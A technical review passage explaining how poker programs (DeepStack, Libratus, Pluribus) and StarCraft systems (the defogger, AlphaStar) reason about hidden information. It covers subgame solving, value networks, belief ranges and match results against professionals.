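The opponent can't see DeepStack's cards, and the value of the opponent's hands depends on every hand DeepStack might hold. DeepStack therefore computes action probabilities for all the hands it could have, then acts using the probabilities for its actual hand. In the Kuhn example, the responder's range starts with 1/3 on each card. The responder always folds the Jack, calls with the Queen a third of the time and always calls with the King, so after a call its range is 1/4 Queen and 3/4 King. Applying Bayes' rule here doesn't require guessing how a player behaves, because the policy is DeepStack's own.

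The third rule is surprising because Loki and Poki adjusted their weights for the opponent's hands after each opponent action. DeepStack can leave its vectors unchanged after the opponent acts because each stored value already reflects the opponent's best action, and no action can be worth more than that. In the Kuhn example, the responder stored the opener's values before the bet and used the same ones after it. The −1/3 for the Queen came from passing, so re-solving could show that an opener who bets would not have the Queen.

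The bet still affects the next decision, because DeepStack re-solves from the actual pot and the hands worth playing may differ after a large bet and a small one. The program also never has to round an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in a table. To test how much such rounding weakens a program, Moravčík and colleagues built one that merged no hands but had a table covering only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response, the testing method that had beaten the older programs, lost to this program by 536 mbb/g when limited to the same bets, but won by 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose from 56 bet sizes on each of the last two rounds.

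Moravčík and colleagues write that continual re-solving, DeepStack's method, "never keeps track of the opponent's range", but their supplement describes an exception in the program. At the first decision of each betting round, where the calculation is largest, DeepStack reuses an estimate of the opponent's range from its last re-solve in the previous round, because finding a suitable range from scratch can take many iterations.

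If the opponent has already acted in the new round, the solver draws their hand from the estimate 90% of the time and uniformly at random the other 10%. The opponent can still opt out with any hand, so the protection remains. If DeepStack acts first, the solver makes the opponent play on 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee when the estimate is wrong. Kubíček and colleagues describe the estimate as only a starting point for the first iteration, but the supplement gives it a larger role.

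### A network that takes beliefs as input

DeepStack cannot re-solve an early decision all the way to the end of the hand. Before the flop and on the flop, it looks ahead to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. From the turn (the fourth shared card) onwards, it solves to the end of the hand, though it groups similar hands when calculating the final round.

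In chess, such a network can take a position and return one number. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) explains that this doesn't work in poker because the value of the same cards also depends on what the players believe. For example, if one player has the second-strongest possible hand and the other has the third-strongest, the first player should win money if they know what the opponent has, but may fold and lose if they think the opponent has something stronger.

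DeepStack's network receives both players' ranges, the pot and the shared cards. To keep the input small, the researchers grouped similar hands into 1,000 buckets, taking the shared cards into account, and gave the network the probability of each bucket for each player. These 2,000 probabilities and the size of the pot make 2,001 inputs. The network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. For each player, it outputs a value for every bucket as a fraction of the pot, and the program converts these into values for individual hands. One player's expected winnings must equal the other's losses, so a final step corrects any mismatch between the two sets of values.

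To train the turn network, the researchers generated 10 million random turn situations and solved each with CFR, which took more than 175 years of processor time on 6,144 cores. They then solved one million flop situations, using the turn network to estimate values later in the hand, and trained a flop network on the results. A third network sped up the calculations before the flop. The ranges in the training situations were also random, and many would never occur in sensible play. The networks need to give reasonable values even for strange ranges, because CFR passes through them on its way to a solution.

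The network receives both players' ranges as input rather than inferring them, and it was never trained to predict an opponent's cards. DeepStack's range starts from the one it has stored, and the opponent's range starts from the opt-out choices in the current CFR round. As the solver looks further ahead, it adjusts both ranges for the actions along the way. Later researchers called the combination of public information and both players' ranges a public belief state, and built other programs around it.

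DeepStack otherwise avoids merging hands and computes a separate policy for each one, but its network gives all the hands in a bucket the same value. Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018), in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, trained one network on buckets of this kind and another on the probabilities of all 1,326 hands. The second network's average error on new examples was 0.0143, about half the first network's 0.0297. The researchers had only 300,000 solved situations, so the gap might be different with DeepStack's 10 million.

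### The guarantee and its exceptions

Theorem 1 in the DeepStack paper limits how exploitable continual re-solving can be. If the error of the value estimates is less than $\epsilon$ and each re-solve uses $T$ iterations of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Better value estimates reduce the first term. Four times as many iterations halve the second. The fuller version in the supplement shows that the errors also add up over a hand, because the limit grows in proportion to the number of re-solves.

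The theorem does not cover DeepStack as it played. Looking only four actions ahead reduces the game from more than $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$, which is still far too many to solve in seconds. DeepStack therefore considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This leaves about $10^7$ decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds with this simplification. The opponent may have a better bet that the calculation left out, and the stored values would then be too low.

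A smaller mismatch concerns the stored values. The proof uses what the opponent could win with the best possible play, while DeepStack stores what the simulated opponent won in self-play. The researchers had no theoretical justification for this choice. They made it because early tests on smaller games suggested that it usually produced less exploitable strategies.

### The match against professionals

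Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against 33 self-described professional poker players from 17 countries, recruited through the International Federation of Poker. Each player had four weeks between 7 November and 12 December 2016 to play 3,000 hands online. The three players with the best results among those who finished won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players finished, and the whole group played 44,852 hands.

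DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb/g, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The interval is wide because results in no-limit poker depend heavily on luck, so the researchers also used a method called AIVAT. For each deal of the cards and each random choice of action by DeepStack, AIVAT estimates how much luck affected the result and subtracts that amount. The estimates come from DeepStack's value function, but AIVAT is provably unbiased even if they are inaccurate. It reduced the standard deviation by 85% and gave a win rate of 486 ± 40, more than 20 standard deviations above zero.

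This correction changed some individual results considerably. Martin Sturc, who took first prize, finished 515 mbb/g ahead of DeepStack, but after the correction he was an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/g behind. Of the eleven players who finished their matches, he was the only one DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

The overall win rate probably overstates DeepStack's strength against professionals. It beat the eleven players who finished by an average of 394 mbb/g, so it must have won about 740 against the 22 who stopped early, nearly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Zarick and colleagues examined the published hands and found that many of the human opponents played far from what professionals and poker programs have established as sound strategy. DeepStack clearly beat this group, but the match doesn't show how it would have done against the best specialists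 in two-player poker.

Local best response failed to exploit DeepStack. It lost by at least 383 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g) with each of the four sets of bets in the paper's main comparison, although it had beaten earlier programs by thousands of mbb/g. It looks only a short way ahead, so a better opponent might still have found a weakness.

Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack from the published description, but changed the turn calculation because the description lacked the original details. Their version also withstood local best response, but it lost to Slumbot, a program that plays from a precomputed table, by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The standard error was 40, so the loss could be due to chance. They then built Supremus, which used the same network design with more training data, more bet sizes and a faster solver. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, with a standard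 error of 44.

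## Libratus and Pluribus, 2017–2019

In January 2017, a month after DeepStack's last match, a program called Libratus beat four professionals who specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019 they introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player games. Both programs start with a policy computed in advance for the whole game, then replace parts of it with more detailed ones during play.

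To compute a replacement, a program has to make assumptions about which hands its opponents might hold. Libratus assumes a range for its opponent once per hand, then relies on stored values much as DeepStack does. Pluribus uses a range for every player throughout.

### Libratus's blueprint

Brown and Sandholm call the precomputed policy a blueprint. It is the solution to a simplified game that has fewer bet sizes and treats some hands as identical in the later rounds. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) reports that the simplified game kept all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. It sorted the 55 million possible combinations of private and shared cards in the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm solved this game with a version of Monte Carlo CFR that often skipped actions that had done very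 poorly so far, which made it about three times as fast.

Libratus plays directly from the blueprint in the first two rounds. From the third round on, or sooner if nobody can bet or raise any more, it computes a new policy that treats every hand separately. It then uses the blueprint only to estimate each hand's value.

### Coin Toss

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game to show why a program can't solve the rest of a hand using only its belief about the opponent's cards. Player 1 sees how a fair coin has landed, and player 2 does not. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2's result is always the opposite of player 1's.

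Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Playing on is then worth $1 - 2q$ to player 1 with heads and $2q - 1$ with tails. A player 1 who knows $q$ picks the better option in each case and earns an average of

$$\tfrac12\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-2q\right) + \tfrac12\max\!\left(-\tfrac12,\;2q-1\right) = \left|\,q - \tfrac14\,\right|$$

Player 2 should therefore guess heads one time in four, which holds player 1 to an average of zero. No guessing rate can do better, because player 1 can always get zero by selling every coin. (A later section of the paper gives the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

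If player 2 starts from the belief that heads and tails are equally likely, guessing heads is worth $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$ on average, as is guessing tails or any mixture of the two. A solver using this belief could therefore return any value of $q$. If it returns $q = 1$, player 1 can sell whenever the coin lands heads, play on whenever it lands tails, and earn 3/4 on average.

The 50/50 belief is correct at equilibrium, but it still doesn't lead to one in four. If player 1 plays on at all, they must do so equally often with heads and tails, since otherwise player 2 would do better by always guessing the more common side.

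Player 2's best policy after player 1 plays on also depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling. If heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the correct rate of guessing heads becomes three in four, although the guessing part of the game and the 50/50 belief are the same as before.

### Unsafe and safe solving

Brown and Sandholm then give Coin Toss a deliberately poor blueprint, in which player 1 plays on 3/4 of the time when the coin lands heads and 1/2 of the time when it lands tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 the full stake of 1. If player 1 knew player 2's strategy, player 1 could earn 1/2 on average.

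Unsafe subgame solving assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of heads after player 1 plays on:

$$\frac{\tfrac34}{\tfrac34 + \tfrac12} = \frac35$$

With this belief, player 2 expects to win 1/5 by guessing heads, so the solver guesses heads every time. Player 1 can now earn 3/4. The new policy exploits an opponent who follows the blueprint, but any other opponent can beat it by more than they could beat the blueprint.

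Safe subgame solving guarantees that the new policy is no more exploitable than the old one. The basic method is the opt-out that DeepStack also uses, in which the simulated opponent may take a stored value instead of playing on. Against the blueprint, playing on is worth 0 with heads and 1/2 with tails. If player 2 never forfeits, neither value rises for any $q$ from 1/2 to 3/4. The blueprint also satisfies this condition, so a safe solver may return it unchanged.

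A method called Maxmargin tries to lower the opponent's value in every case. Each reduction is called a margin, and Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss this gives $q = 5/8$, with a margin of 1/4 for both heads and tails.

Brown and Sandholm's addition, Reach subgame solving, takes account of earlier mistakes. Under the blueprint, player 1 makes a mistake by playing on with heads, giving up a sale worth 1/2 for something worth 0. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing on with heads rise to 1/2 without making it better than selling, and can concentrate on tails. This moves the Maxmargin answer to $q = 1/2$.

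| Method | Chance that player 2 guesses heads | Most that player 1 can earn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 tails and 1/4 forfeit | 1/2 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opt-out with blueprint values, no forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Opt-out with equilibrium values | 1/4 | 0 |

The last row uses the values player 1 would have if player 2 guessed perfectly, 1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails. Only $q = 1/4$ keeps both values from rising, so the solver finds the equilibrium without knowing how often player 1 plays on with each side.

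The Reach adjustment matters in poker because players should rarely keep some hands into the later rounds. A seven and a two of different suits is the worst starting hand in two-player hold'em, and a good player folds it at once. Earlier safe methods defended against this hand as carefully as against any other. Libratus lets the hand become slightly more valuable to the opponent in later rounds, as long as playing it that far is still a mistake. This is a weak inference about the opponent's cards, based on how much a player loses by keeping a hand, without any estimate of how often the opponent keeps it.

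### How accurate the values and ranges need to be

Libratus doesn't know the equilibrium values, so it estimates them from its blueprint. A rough policy can still give good estimates. In a shortened form of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved a version 0.02% of the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting policies by 112 mbb/g in the first seat and 21 mbb/g in the second. But the small version gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g for the second player's expected winnings, close to the true figure of about 37.

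They also proved that errors in the estimated values can raise exploitability only by a limited amount. If every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value, Maxmargin with estimates gives a policy whose exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest that any change to those subgames could achieve. Unsafe solving has no comparable limit when the range it assumes for the opponent is wrong.

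Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches in games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, in mbb/g:

| Game | Blueprint alone | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

(The 2017 paper gives figures for the small game that are a tenth of these, so one of the two papers has misplaced a decimal point. The comparison between methods is the same either way.)

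Unsafe solving was the best method in the small game but did very badly in the large one. This seems hard to predict from the game alone, since Brown and Sandholm found that unsafe solving reduced exploitability by more than three-quarters with two cruder blueprints for the same large game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) separately reports margins, where a negative number means that the opponent gains with at least one hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, Maxmargin achieved a margin of about 101 chips, the basic opt-out about 9, and unsafe solving −519, a loss of more than five big blinds.

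Even so, Libratus uses unsafe solving once per hand, when play first reaches the third betting round. Brown and Sandholm mention this only in a note, where they explain that the method often works well in practice and needs less precomputed information. For this solve, Libratus assumes the opponent's range is what it would be if they had followed the blueprint through the first two rounds. Every later solve is safe, but safe solving guarantees only that the existing policy will not get worse. If the assumed range was wrong, the later solves may therefore leave some of the resulting errors uncorrected.

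### Unfamiliar bets and overnight additions

The blueprint contains a limited set of bet sizes. Suppose it includes bets of $100 and $200, and the opponent bets $150. Bayes' rule gives no range, because the blueprint assigns that bet zero probability with every hand.

From the third round on, when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include, Libratus adds it to its model and solves the game that follows. For each possible hand, the simulated opponent can play on or take the value of the best bet that the blueprint did include. The solver looks for a reply that leaves the opponent no better off for having chosen the new bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving because Libratus repeats it after every further bet outside its model.

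They tested nested safe solving in a small game where one player could bet three-quarters of the pot and the other player's model left that size out. A program that rounded the bet to a size in its model was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/g. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119. An unsafe version, which had to go back to a point before the bet where a range still existed, was exploitable by 148. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from computing a reply to the actual bet rather than from safety.

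In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded most unfamiliar bets, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each night during the match, Libratus therefore chose three of the first-round bet sizes they had used, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint, and computed replies to them. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the reply to the blueprint.

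This differs from the opponent modelling in Loki and Poki, which estimated how a particular person played. Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill, then mostly filled them with equilibrium play that would work against anyone. As a partial exception, some of the new replies assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size, and Libratus used these only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

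### Libratus against four specialists

Brown and Sandholm first tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g (all intervals are 95%). With nested solving, and with play restricted to Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes, Libratus won by 59 ± 28. The complete version won by 63 ± 28. The blueprint was no better than the old champion, so computation during play accounts for most of the advantage.

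The match against humans lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou received $20,000 each for taking part and split another $120,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g overall and beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a standard error of about 40 mbb/g. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides adapted during the match. The margin is so large that correcting for this is unlikely to change the conclusion that Libratus was stronger.

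The result is better evidence of strength than DeepStack's larger win rate of 486 mbb/g. Libratus's opponents were specialists in the two-player game, and they played an average of 30,000 hands each, while DeepStack's played 3,000 or fewer.

### How Pluribus tracks everyone's hands

With six players, solving to the end of the hand takes far too long in the early rounds, and stored values for one opponent's hands no longer describe the situation. Pluribus instead keeps a range for every player, including itself, which gives a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). These are the probabilities for an outside observer who can't see anyone's cards, so each starts at 1/1,326, even for pairs that contain a card in Pluribus's own hand.

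When a betting round ends, Pluribus updates the ranges with Bayes' rule. This requires the probability that each player would have acted as they did with each possible pair of cards, which Pluribus can't observe. It uses its own policy instead, taken from its latest search or, if it hasn't yet searched during the hand, from the blueprint. In effect, it treats each opponent as playing the way it would in their seat with the same cards.

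Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this is unsafe solving. They chose it because careful versions of it tend to win more in direct play than safe methods do. It is also about four times faster in six-player poker, where players fold most hands immediately and the solver can ignore any hand with zero probability.

They reduce the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the current betting round instead of at the latest decision. The search fixes the ranges at that starting point but not the opponents' policies from there on, even for actions they have already taken in the round. If an opponent makes a bet that the model lacks, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the same starting point. The new search can also reconsider which hands would have led to the earlier bets.

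Pluribus treats its own past actions differently. When it searches again, it fixes the probabilities of the actions it has already chosen, but only for the hand it actually holds. Otherwise, if two actions were equally good, the new search might always choose the one Pluribus did not take, and the rest of the new policy would make no sense for its actual situation.

### Why it plans for hands it does not have

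Like DeepStack, Pluribus computes a policy for every hand it could hold before it acts on its actual cards. How much a bet earns with one hand depends on which other hands the player would bet. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of a player who bets only with the best possible hand. The opponents will fold every time, so the hand will win very little.

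### Four ways to finish the hand

When Pluribus searches on the first betting round, the search stops at the end of that round. On the second, if more than two players remain, it stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases it continues to the end of the hand. When a search stops early, Pluribus has to estimate the value of each position where it stops.

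Brown and Sandholm judged that a value network like DeepStack's would take too much computation for six players, because producing its training data would mean solving a huge number of situations with different ranges. But a single value for each position doesn't work, because opponents can change how they play beyond the point where the search stops.

When the search in Pluribus reaches its limit, each remaining player chooses one of four policies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three is a copy of the blueprint that favours one action, either folding, calling or raising. The copy multiplies that action's probability by five, then scales all the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the copy that favours folding uses weights of 50, 60 and 30, so it folds about 36% of the time, calls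 43% and raises 21%.

Players may also mix the four strategies. They must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them, so simulated opponents can't base it on cards they don't see. CFR treats the choice as one more action. If Pluribus's policy up to that point is unbalanced, for example by folding too often to later bets, opponents can profit by choosing the copy that raises more. The solver then adjusts the policy to counter this.

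The idea comes from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), which proved that in two-player games the result is part of a Nash equilibrium if the opponent has enough policies to choose from. Four is far fewer than the proof would need for poker, but *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that a very small number gives strong play in practice. In the two-player version, only the opponent chose among policies, which made the program too defensive. In Pluribus, the program also chooses among the four.

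### What the theory no longer guarantees

The guarantees that CFR converges to a Nash equilibrium and that equilibrium play is safe both require two players with opposite interests, so neither holds with six players.

In games with more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium might not help. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately computes one and takes a position from it, the three will probably not be evenly spaced, and some will want to move. In two-player zero-sum games, players can compute their equilibria separately and the combination is still an equilibrium.

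The proofs for safe subgame solving also apply only to two-player games of this kind, although Pluribus uses unsafe search, which lacks that protection anyway. CFR has a weaker guarantee that holds for any number of players. Over many rounds of training, its average result approaches that of the best single fixed policy in hindsight, given what the other simulated players did. This guarantee doesn't cover how the finished program will do against five humans. Brown and Sandholm accept this and aim for consistent wins against professionals.

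### Pluribus against professionals

In the first of two test formats, one copy of Pluribus played five humans at a time, chosen each day from a group of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study each other's habits, and the researchers did not try to hide which player was Pluribus. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand.

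Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25.0, after AIVAT had removed much of the luck. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was ahead, using a one-tailed test that gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. They excluded 13 hands played beyond the planned 10,000; including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb/g.

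In the second format, one human played five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each. Each was paid $2,000, and whichever did better received another $2,000. The copies did not know who their opponents were and did not adapt to them, so they could not work together against the human. To further reduce the effect of luck, a sixth copy replayed each hand from the human's seat, and the researchers subtracted its result from the human's.

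Ferguson lost 25.2 mbb/g with a standard error of 20.2, and Elias lost 40.2 with a standard error of 21.9. Their average loss was 32.7 with a standard error of 14.9, which gives a p-value of 0.014 and a 95% interval from about 4 to 62. Ferguson's result alone is not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments make it likely that Pluribus was better than these professionals, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The evidence for Libratus is considerably stronger.

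Pluribus also needed little computing power. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During play it ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus.

### What the ranges show

Anyone with a working copy of Pluribus could stop it between betting rounds and print the probability of every hand for every player. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but not the program, because they considered a release too risky when people play poker for money.

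The printed numbers would describe an opponent who plays like Pluribus. In Kuhn poker, a responder who held the Queen and assumed the opener followed Kuhn's solution would put the chance of a King at 3/4 after every bet, even if the opener always or never bluffed. Pluribus likewise doesn't learn from its opponents' habits, so it assigns the same range to two players who make the same bets, even if one of them bluffs constantly. Loki and Poki would at least have begun to distinguish between the two players.

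Even the range Pluribus assigns to itself is slightly inaccurate, because it updates ranges with the average policy from CFR but acts on the policy from the last iteration. It does this to avoid some poor actions that remain in the average.

Libratus's blueprint range at the start of the third round can be inspected in the same way. The later safe solves also produce a range for the opponent, but it comes from the simulated opponent's decisions to play on or opt out, so it is even less a prediction of what a particular person holds.

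The win rates don't show how accurate these ranges were. Brown and Sandholm reported how much Pluribus won, but not how much probability it had given to the cards that the professionals turned over at showdown. A program can assign the wrong range to a human opponent and still win if its own policy is hard enough to exploit.

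## AlphaStar and unseen units in StarCraft, 2018–2019

In 2018, researchers at Facebook trained a network, the "defogger", to predict the enemy units that a StarCraft player cannot see, and measured its accuracy against recordings that showed where the units really were. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players without a component dedicated to such predictions. It carries a learned memory from one moment to the next, but its training did not directly require that memory to contain an estimate of the enemy's army.

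### What scouting costs

In StarCraft, a worker sent to scout the enemy base can't gather resources while it scouts. Looking around the map also takes the player's attention, because the screen shows only part of the map in detail.

Scouting helps a player only if they later act on what they find. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by a member of the DeepMind team, gives the example of the Banshee, a flying unit that can become invisible. To exploit an opponent with weak defences against it, a player has to scout those defences, construct several buildings, produce the Banshee, research invisibility and then control the unit well. Choi points out that skipping any of these steps is worse than never trying the plan. A program that learns by trial and error will therefore rarely be rewarded for its early attempts at scouting.

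A program also can't list everything the fog might hide. In the defogger paper, *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) estimate that a single unit can be in about $10^{45}$ states, counting its position, health, speed and other properties. With 50 units on each side, that gives $(10^{45})^{100} = 10^{4500}$ combinations. (The paper prints $100^{10^{45}}$, with the base and exponent swapped.) Many of these could never occur in a game, but the rest are still too many to list.

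### The defogger

The defogger divides the map into squares and estimates only how many units of each type are in each one, leaving out the rest of the game state, such as the units' health. On the largest maps, which have 16 × 16 squares, it makes 29,440 estimates for the enemy's units, one for each of 115 unit types in each square. Like separate estimates for each square in Stratego, these don't capture how the contents of different squares are related.

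At each step, the network receives the number of visible units of each type in each square, the terrain, and the two players' races. (StarCraft has three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings.) The steps are at least five seconds apart, and a recurrent memory carries information from one to the next. The network predicts unit counts and also which types of building the enemy has anywhere on the map.

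Synnaeve and colleagues trained the network on 59,060 recorded human games of StarCraft: Brood War, the older of the two StarCraft games. A recording contains both what each player saw and what was actually there, so it supplies the correct answers for training. They then tested the network on 3,297 other games, using only minutes 3 to 11 of each.

They compared it with three simple rules of the kind that StarCraft programs already used. The first leaves each hidden unit where the player last saw it, until the player looks there again and finds nothing. The second never removes a unit the player has seen. The third also infers what the enemy must have built to produce the units seen so far. This inference uses only the rules of the game, like the deductions about pieces that DeepNash receives.

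The table gives the results for predictions 15 seconds ahead. Precision is the share of predicted units that were really there, and recall is the share of real units that the method predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Hidden units: precision | Hidden units: recall | Hidden units: F1 | Enemy buildings: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen position | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
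| Never forget | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Never forget, plus rules | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Defogger | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The rules already predicted well which buildings the enemy had, so the defogger improved on them only slightly. It improved much more on units, which move around. When predicting the present rather than 15 seconds ahead, it scored 0.45 on hidden units, against 0.27 for the best simple method. Still, about half of the units it predicted were not where it placed them.

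Synnaeve and colleagues also measured the error in the predicted counts, on a scale that is only useful for comparisons. The defogger's error was 0.43, while predicting no hidden units at all gave an error of 1.13. Leaving each unit where the player last saw it was slightly worse, at 1.25, because a unit that has moved causes two errors, one in the square it left and one in the square it entered.

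The defogger learned where human players tend to put their armies, so its predictions could be much worse against an opponent with unusual habits.

### What the predictions added to a bot

Synnaeve and colleagues next gave the predictions to a strong rule-based program, or bot, that played as Zerg. They let the bot use the predictions for choosing what to build, for tactics (where to place its army and when to fight) or for both. As a comparison, they also gave it the true unit counts. The bot played 1,820 games in each setting against other bots, and these are the percentages it won:

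| Information about hidden units | Used for building | Used for tactics | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond normal vision | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| True counts | 66 | 57 | 72 |
| Defogger, present moment | 62 | 57 | 59 |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 59 | 50 | 49 |

For building decisions, the five-second predictions helped as much as the true information did. If the games were independent, the gain of five percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the predictions never improved the bot's tactics, and the 30-second predictions made its tactics much worse.

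Even the true counts lowered the win rate when used for tactics, so the predictions were not necessarily too poor for that purpose. The researchers had not changed the bot's rules, which its designers had tuned for normal vision. The predicted counts also rose and fell over time. The army attacked when the prediction was too low, then retreated when it became too high, losing units for nothing. Building decisions are slower, so these errors had time to average out.

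### What AlphaStar can see

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, the sequel to Brood War. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar as a single network that receives what the player can see and chooses actions directly. Its main input is a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, position and other properties of each. It also receives an overview map and numbers such as its own resources and the time.

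The list of units that AlphaStar receives from the game leaves out enemy units in the fog. Vinyals and colleagues note that an enemy building stays on the list as a "snapshot" after AlphaStar loses sight of it, so AlphaStar doesn't need to remember that the building exists. An enemy tank that drives back into the fog disappears from the list, and AlphaStar can then keep track of it only through its own memory.

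AlphaStar also has to choose where to look. It sees full details only inside a camera window, and moving the camera is an action. It may take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, so moving the camera can leave fewer actions for everything else. In a test of early versions against the strongest of the game's standard built-in bots, AlphaStar won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it.

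The network turns each item on the list into a vector. A transformer then updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others, so the vector for one tank can reflect which units are near it. The network also places these vectors on the map at the units' positions, so it can combine them with the terrain. In the researchers' tests, adding the transformer raised the win rate against the built-in bot from 36% to 71%, and placing the vectors on the map raised it to 87%.

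All of this goes into a long short-term memory (LSTM). The network uses the LSTM's output and the current observation to choose an action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. It does not output an estimate of the enemy's hidden units.

### How an LSTM keeps and overwrites information

An LSTM stores a vector of numbers, $c$, and updates it at every step $t$:

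$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The three "gates" $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the result to pass on as the output $h_t$. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current input and the previous output. Training sets the weights in that calculation, so the network learns when to keep information and when to replace it.

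Suppose one entry of $c$ has the value 1 because AlphaStar has seen a group of enemy tanks. If that entry's $f$ is 1 and its $i$ is 0, the entry stays at 1 after the tanks disappear into the fog. If AlphaStar later destroys the tanks, $f$ can fall to 0 and $i$ can rise to 1, which replaces the old value with a new one.

Small differences in $f$ near 1 have a large effect over time. AlphaStar observes the game about every 370 milliseconds, or roughly 324 times in two minutes. After two minutes, an entry that keeps 99% of its value at each step has 4% left, while one that keeps 99.9% has 72% left.

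An LSTM can also estimate what it has not seen. After AlphaStar sees an enemy factory, for example, an entry in the LSTM's memory could rise gradually to reflect the tanks that the factory has probably produced since. That would be a belief about hidden units, but the LSTM's equations don't guarantee that it will form. A real LSTM may also spread one fact across many entries, so we can't expect a single entry to represent the number of tanks.

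The tests of AlphaStar's components don't include a version without the LSTM, so they don't show how much the memory contributed. A strong program for a game with hidden information doesn't always need recurrent memory. DeepNash, for example, plays Stratego without it.

### Human games and a league of opponents

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people. The researchers trained the network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict each player's next action from what that player had seen. The defogger also learned from recordings, but it was trained to predict the hidden units rather than the player's actions.

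Imitation can still lead the network to remember what it has seen. If people often prepare a defence two minutes after seeing a particular unit, a network that remembers the unit will predict their actions better. But it only needs to remember what helps it predict those actions. It can also learn to send out a scout when people usually do, without learning to use what the scout finds.
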